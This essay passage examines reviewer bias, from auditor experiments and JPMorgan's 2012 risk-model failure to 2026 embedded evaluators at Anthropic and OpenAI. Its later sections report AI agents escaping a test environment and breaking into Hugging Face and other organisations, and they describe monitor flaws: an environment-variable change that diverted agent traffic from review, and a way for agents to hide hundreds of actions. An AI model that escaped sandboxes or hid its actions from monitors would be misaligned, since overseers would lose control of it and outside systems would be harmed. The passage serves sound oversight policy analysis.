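The 0.85 figure is the top of a range, and the averages don't show which experts were biased. The researchers compared the two sides only with each other, so they couldn't tell which had moved further from a neutral score. The experts did one job and never had to defend their scores under cross-examination. That might have made them more careful, but in real cases lawyers also choose their experts and can hire them again, which might make the bias worse. Daniel Murrie, the lead researcher, doubted that experts notice the bias in themselves, telling Pacific Standard, "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?" (*Bias in the Court*).

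### Auditors and their clients

A company's outside auditor is more like an attacker hired by a detector's builder, because the company pays the auditor to judge its own accounts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them. They call this process moral seduction.

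Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short descriptions of difficult accounts. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

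This difference of 0.4 accounts per auditor is statistically significant (p = 0.037) but imprecise. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from under one percentage point to about 15. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company, but this effect was not statistically significant.

The experiment may understate the problem, because the auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They also had unusual reasons to be strict, since they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the title could also have increased the bias they showed, by letting some of them guess what the researchers hoped to find.

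In a second experiment, Moore and his co-authors recruited 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each advised by an agent. After advising their side, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation and could earn a bonus for coming close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors. A third experiment used the same company and another 112 people, but varied how well the agents knew the people they advised.

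| Average private valuation | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, with different pay schemes | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Third experiment, with closer or more distant relationships | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

Agents were therefore still biased when nobody on their side would see the answer and the researchers were paying them to be accurate. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Agents were also overconfident. In the third experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

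Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from a favourable valuation. Neither the pay scheme nor the closeness of the relationship made a significant difference. But each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results give some reason to doubt that removing a reviewer's bonus for good news would be enough to prevent bias, but they don't show that pay has no effect.

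Suppose, as an invented example, that neutral reviewers approve 90 of every 100 sound detectors and 30 of every 100 flawed ones. A sound detector is then 3 times as likely as a flawed one to be approved, and a flawed detector is 7 times as likely as a sound one to be rejected. If loyalty adds eight approvals per hundred in both groups, as in the auditors' experiment, the first figure falls to about 2.6 and the second rises to 31. A loyal reviewer's approval is therefore slightly weaker evidence than a neutral reviewer's, but a loyal reviewer's objection is much stronger evidence. JPMorgan's managers had an objection of that kind before they used their new risk model.

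### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its traders in London also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a large collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank measured the risk with a figure called value at risk, or VaR. At the 95% level, VaR is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty:

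P(daily loss > VaR) = 0.05.

The bank set limits on VaR, and a figure above the limit was supposed to warn managers that the traders were taking too much risk. The model therefore did much the same job as a detector.

In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own limit and the limit for the whole bank. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) reprints part of a report by US Senate investigators on what followed. The office's analysts concluded that the existing model overstated the risk. In late January, while the limits were still being exceeded, the bank hurriedly adopted a new one without the approval it should have obtained from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

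The new model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a list of points from the investigation. With a cut that size, a hypothetical portfolio with a value at risk of $120 million and a limit of $100 million would go from 20% over the limit to 40% under it without the traders selling anything.

A lower figure could be legitimate, since the old model might have been too cautious. But the bank had changed the measure after failing the test, which is justified only if there is good independent evidence for the new measure. So it mattered who had built the new model and who had checked it.

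### Who built it and who reviewed it

The bank's own Task Force reported in January 2013 that a quantitative analyst in the Chief Investment Office had built the model. He had not built a VaR model before, and he reported to one of the traders whose risk it would measure.

A separate team, the Model Review Group, had to approve the model. It found that staff calculated VaR on spreadsheets, copying figures from one to another by hand, and called the process "error prone". The group still approved the model, on the condition that the office automate the calculation. The bank put the model into use but never upgraded its computer systems to do this.

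After the losses, the bank found an error of the kind the reviewers had warned about. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations give

10 / 105 ≈ 9.5% and 10 / 210 ≈ 4.8%.

The spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so this halved every movement measured this way and made the market look calmer than it was. The error may not explain the whole 50% fall in VaR, because the new model also differed from the old one in other ways, and the Task Force could not establish how much the error contributed.

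Automation alone would have preserved a wrong formula, but rewriting the calculation to automate it would have given somebody a reason to read it line by line. The reviewers could also have refused approval until they had checked the spreadsheets themselves.

According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, JPMorgan disclosed on 10 May 2012 that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of April. The total loss reached at least $6.2 billion. The faulty model was only partly responsible, because traders had chosen the positions and managers had ignored other warnings. According to Insider Monkey's list, another of the bank's risk measures had indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion, but an important risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage".

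### Pressure on the reviewers

The bank's correspondence shows that the trader wanted quick approval and urged the analyst who reported to him to keep pressing the reviewers. The effect of this pressure is much harder to show. The Task Force found some evidence that it had made the reviewers hurry, and thought they might therefore have been more willing to overlook problems.

| What the investigations established | What remained an inference |
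|---|---|
| The analyst's superior wanted the model approved quickly and encouraged pressure on the reviewers | The pressure made the reviewers less strict |
| The reviewers knew that the process was error-prone and approved it | They would have refused if nobody had pressed them |
| The bank adopted the model during a breach, and the calculated risk halved | Staff were more interested in a lower figure than an accurate one |

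Investigators had the most evidence for the last inference. The Senate report describes traders, risk staff and analysts who often criticized the accuracy of risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. It also says that managers largely ignored breaches of the portfolio's limits or ended them by raising the limit. It is less clear why the reviewers approved the model. They may have felt under pressure, or they may have thought spreadsheets would be adequate for a few months. The auditors' experiment suggests that the reviewers themselves might not have known which reason led them to approve it.

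The reporting line therefore seems to have mattered most for the model's builder. The trader had direct authority over the analyst but not over the Model Review Group, so the bank had made the most important separation, between building the model and reviewing it. Some risk managers elsewhere in the office did not think they were independent enough to challenge its practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

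The investigators had loyalties too. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the Task Force as a management review, assisted by outside lawyers, with a board committee regularly reviewing its progress. In *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013), the journalist Stephen Gandel pointed out that the Task Force's report described its views on the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions "he himself has reached". But the report also contained damaging details about the model and the pressure to approve it, so the bank's managers could record facts that embarrassed the bank.

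According to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*, the Task Force blamed a series of operational errors in the new model for hiding the losses. But the Senate investigators put more weight on the wish to report less risk. Both explanations fit the facts, because people who want a low figure are less likely to look for an error that produces one.

The bank also had a say in whether the episode counted as a change of model. It told the SEC that securities law had not required it to disclose the change, because it had made only an "interim change" and reversed it before filing its quarterly report in May, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*. That may be a sound reading of the law, but investors learned only after the losses that the reported risk had come from a different calculation. At the Senate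 hearing, an OCC official agreed that the new measurements should have been a red flag, Mother Jones reported in *I Can’t Keep This Going*.

### Effective challenge

US regulators had described how banks should review models nine months before JPMorgan adopted this one. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It named three requirements:

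- **Incentives:** The reviewers should generally have no stake in whether the model passes.
- **Competence:** They must understand the model well enough to find its faults.
- **Influence:** The bank must act on what they find.

JPMorgan's reviewers were at least competent enough to identify the spreadsheets as a danger. Whether their incentives were sound depends on how much the pressure affected them. They clearly lacked influence, because the bank used the model without meeting their condition. A reviewer with no personal stake can write an accurate report and still lack the influence to get it acted on.

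Regulators' 2011 guidance allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and did further work. This division also makes sense for AI detectors, since the builders usually know best where a system is fragile.

On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC withdrew its own copy of the 2011 text in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, for which reviewers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer includes incentives, although the agencies mention conflicts between builders' and validators' reporting lines elsewhere in the document.

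The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. JPMorgan's case partly supports this, since having a separate review group did not prevent the failure. But rigour may itself depend on separation, since the experiments suggest that people who share the builder's interests find it harder to be rigorous, even when they try.

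The new guidance also lets a bank use a model before validation when the business need is urgent. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected and consider controls such as restricting its use. This is reasonable in an emergency, but a trader who has exceeded a risk limit will also think the need is urgent. A bank could guard against this by setting a date after which it automatically returns to the old model unless the reviewers have confirmed that the office has met their conditions.

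Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the 2026 guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing, and plan to ask for information about banks' use of both. The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that flags fraudulent payments, but probably not a chatbot's safety classifier built from a generative language model.

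### From reviewing a model to breaking a detector

A model reviewer gives an opinion about how a system will perform, and colleagues can talk the reviewer out of a doubt about spreadsheets. An attacker can produce a malicious file that the detector misses, and persuasion can't change that result. If the attacker keeps the file, anyone with the same version of the detector can repeat the test. The forensic experiment is consistent with this difference, since allegiance affected scores less when the instrument required less judgement.

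Loyalty is therefore more likely to affect how people interpret a break than whether they admit it happened. For example, after its public challenge, Anthropic still had to decide which of the successful methods were universal. An internal attacker can also call a break unrealistic or minor, and may be right. Letting an outside attacker work inside the company, as some AI companies now do, does not settle who makes those decisions. Murrie's experts were outsiders too, and their beliefs about who was paying them shifted their scores.

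Loyalty can also affect how long people keep attacking. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each day of finding a break. The chance of finding at least one in n days is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 40% after 10 days and 87% after 40. An employee who respects the builders and thinks the detector is good may stop after ten days and truthfully report that no attack worked. Nobody has softened a finding, because there is none to soften. A reader can allow for this only if the report states how much time and access the attacker had, and who decided when to stop.

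The JPMorgan case cannot show how often any of this happens. Investigators examined the bank's model review because the bank had lost billions. Internal reviewers may prevent many failures that outsiders never hear about, since stopping a bad model does not lead to public hearings. They also have access to code, data and colleagues that an outside attacker may lack, which is an advantage if the organisation lets them use it.

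## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access like an employee's. The arrangement is meant to combine the inside access of JPMorgan's model reviewers, who worked for the bank, with the freedom of outside attackers, who usually see much less.

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, afterwards committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised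 independent evaluators "employee-like" access too. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

At the end of September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary, and evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on when negotiating with the companies.

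### What the companies put in place

Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much more access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

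OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

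| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
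| Publication | No company veto, but narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Two reports, with possible redactions of the evidence | One report, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

By late November Anthropic had roughly kept its promise with one evaluator, but OpenAI had not. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to such criticism that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that credible groups had gained any access, but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as honouring the White House accord, which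 asks for much less than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge.

### What evaluators can find from inside

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. The employee found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. An outsider could have tested the monitor on thousands of suspicious transcripts without finding this flaw, because it affected which transcripts reached the monitor.

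From 21 July to 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's monitoring system. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the system. The researchers also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

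Working inside also lets evaluators start earlier. Until recently, they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside a company can also ask follow-up questions. When METR and Redwood investigated that attack, they asked OpenAI how it had assembled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

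### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A company can influence an evaluation's findings by choosing the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both select theirs, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds. Charnock and colleagues point out that even international nuclear inspectors need the consent of the state they inspect. No public example has emerged of either company rejecting an evaluator for being too critical, though a company that did so could easily give another reason.

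Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, the consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but the managers of the joint business group have an interest in keeping Anthropic happy.

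Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which will supply only computing, devices and desks. This removes one source of pressure, but the auditors' experiment suggests that people can be biased even when no fee is at stake.

### Scope, access and time

METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI agreed to a first assessment of one training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it could miss a problem that appears only in another run. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures.

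Apollo's scope is narrow in a more useful way, because it consists of four claims to test: training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has therefore stated its claims before the attack, though some are more precise than others. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use. But OpenAI could dismiss a test that provoked subversion as unrealistic, and it specifies no detection rate for "detectable".

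OpenAI also decides which of its employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report that managers had ignored a fault in a monitor therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo in substance until OpenAI was involved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

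The company can also limit the evaluators' time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave the team investigating the Hugging Face attack two days on site, then invited it back twice, for six days in all. The investigators could not query the model involved. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Their findings were still damaging to OpenAI, but the short time on site limited how much anyone could conclude about what they had not found.

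### Review, reply and publication

The company usually reads evaluators' findings before the public does. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Lawyers might be checking for secrets, but a communications department also looks after the company's reputation.

Editing can change a report's effect without removing any finding. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said that their main conclusions had survived. That may be true, but protecting trade secrets is no reason to change tone or emphasis, which can mislead readers, as they do in the trapdoor paper's abstract.

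After the summer test of its monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, to let OpenAI redact it, and not to disclose the redactions on their own authority. After the March exercise at Anthropic, METR sent the company a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff (METR, 2026). Most METR employees therefore could not at first check their colleague's full account. METR published more detailed results in May.

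The company can also publish a reply alongside a finding, which can soften it. When METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the exercise, OpenAI said it had already patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this, so readers had to rely on the company's claim, as Cylance's customers had in 2019.

Reuters reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, despite their September statements. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic disputed that this account described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it may approve new evaluators' reports until they have learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did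 not want the right to approve full reports, only to have confidential information redacted.

OpenAI's November agreements are stricter than that reply suggests. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Evaluators work inside a company mainly to see what outsiders cannot, so this restriction covers some of the findings that most justify the arrangement. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

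Some reports have been critical despite company review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to, among other things, the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. The same month, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. This statement lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without revealing the redacted information.

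After the findings are published, the company still decides what to do about them. OpenAI's reported patches show that a company will act on some findings, at least when the fix is fairly easy. No public record shows an embedded evaluator objecting to a release, so nobody knows how either company would respond.

### Colleagues and future employers

Evaluators who share an office with builders may come to like and trust them, and may need their cooperation every day. They also need companies to invite them in, and METR ended its account of the March exercise by asking other AI companies to get in touch. There is no documented case of an embedded evaluator softening a finding to please a host or a future employer, but the experiments on loyalty suggest that evaluators who did so might not notice.

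Charnock and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before evaluators may join a competitor of the company they assessed, so that they cannot take its secrets with them. They compare this with a US rule that makes senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The bank rule, however, discourages examiners from being lenient in the hope of a job at that bank. An evaluator barred only from joining OpenAI's competitors could still hope for a job at OpenAI.

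The builders' employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees who believe his account have a reason to tell evaluators less, even if he is wrong about the dismissals.

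### Why the companies want some control

Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A full account of how agents can evade a monitor is useful to anyone who wants to evade it. Both companies also fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

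These concerns are legitimate, but they are hard to separate from the wish to avoid embarrassment, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Charnock and colleagues also admit that inviting evaluators in exposes a company to legal risk. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, companies can avoid this legal risk by refusing it, and may regret accepting it.

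### NASA's three kinds of independence

NASA has long faced a similar problem with software for spacecraft. Its Independent Verification and Validation programme checks the software of important missions, and follows an engineering standard that divides independence into three parts:

- **Technical:** The reviewers did not develop the software, and they form their own understanding of it, with their own tools where possible.
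- **Managerial:** A separate organisation decides what to examine, by which methods and when, and can report problems without the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** The developers do not control the reviewers' budget, so they cannot end an inconvenient inquiry by cutting its money.

An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. Transluce has considerable financial independence from OpenAI for this pilot and can use some of its own tools, but OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce further access. Accenture's specialists may be technically independent of Anthropic's builders, but Anthropic pays them. METR has more managerial independence at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where it can set priorities only within one training run.

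NASA also has the advantage that its reviewers and developers ultimately serve the same agency, whose leaders want the spacecraft to work and can settle disputes between them. This is hard to copy, and Anthropic and METR have no common superior who could play that role.

### Proposals for money, staff and conflicts of interest

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want to separate paying for evaluations from conducting them. They discuss a fund that would collect money, select qualified evaluators and pay them, without burdening taxpayers. This would make evaluators financially independent, since a company could not punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. It would not help an evaluator if the company refused access to its Slack messages. Kalkar and colleagues concede that much of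 the structure and knowledge this system needs does not exist yet.

The evaluators' open letter handles conflicts of interest more simply, by ruling out other significant business with the company. This rule would be cheaper than building a fund and would probably exclude Accenture. But nonprofits would have to find money elsewhere, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist quoted by CNBC, thinks evaluators lack a viable business model.

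Rotating evaluators would limit their familiarity with the company. US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, even if the same firm continues. For AI evaluators, rotation conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' advice that assessment should be continuous, so that evaluators can follow changes and respond quickly to incidents. Few organisations are qualified for this work, and each new team would have to learn the company's systems. Replacing individuals but keeping the organisation, as auditors do, would lose less knowledge, but the organisation would still want to be invited back.

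### Proposals for publication, legal protection and escalation

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. They admit that this creates reputational and legal risks for companies, and mention reducing those risks with a clause that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause would defeat much of the purpose, because the company could withdraw after reading a damaging draft.

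Legal protections can cover the company or the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to warn the company if a court demands their records, and to seek confidential treatment for those records. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for evaluators to be protected from retaliation by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine. Even if a company agreed to both protections, an employee who speaks to an evaluator without permission might not be protected.

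Charnock and colleagues propose a written procedure for disagreements. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Transluce can already take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, but the published terms give no deadline for an answer. In a six-week pilot, a two-week wait for a decision on access would use up a third of the time. A deadline would therefore need a default outcome if the company missed it, such as granting the request or letting the evaluator publish the refusal, so that the company couldn't get its way by delaying.

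### Who could stop a release

None of these measures would let an evaluator stop a company from releasing a model. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to eventually go to a government body, which might or might not have the power to act. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to judge whether a system meets set requirements, and other institutions to decide which risks justify intervention. They would also limit each finding to the version and use the evaluator examined, so a company could not apply an old approval to a new model.

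Some governments are moving beyond voluntary arrangements. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits. California has created a system for recognising qualified evaluators but does not require anyone to use them. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. None of these measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, gives the evaluator a veto.

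There is a reasonable case against such a veto. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test setting, so an evaluator could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. A government could instead delay a release until the company publicly answers any serious finding, and leave the final decision to a regulator. The evaluator would still need to be free to tell the regulator what it found.
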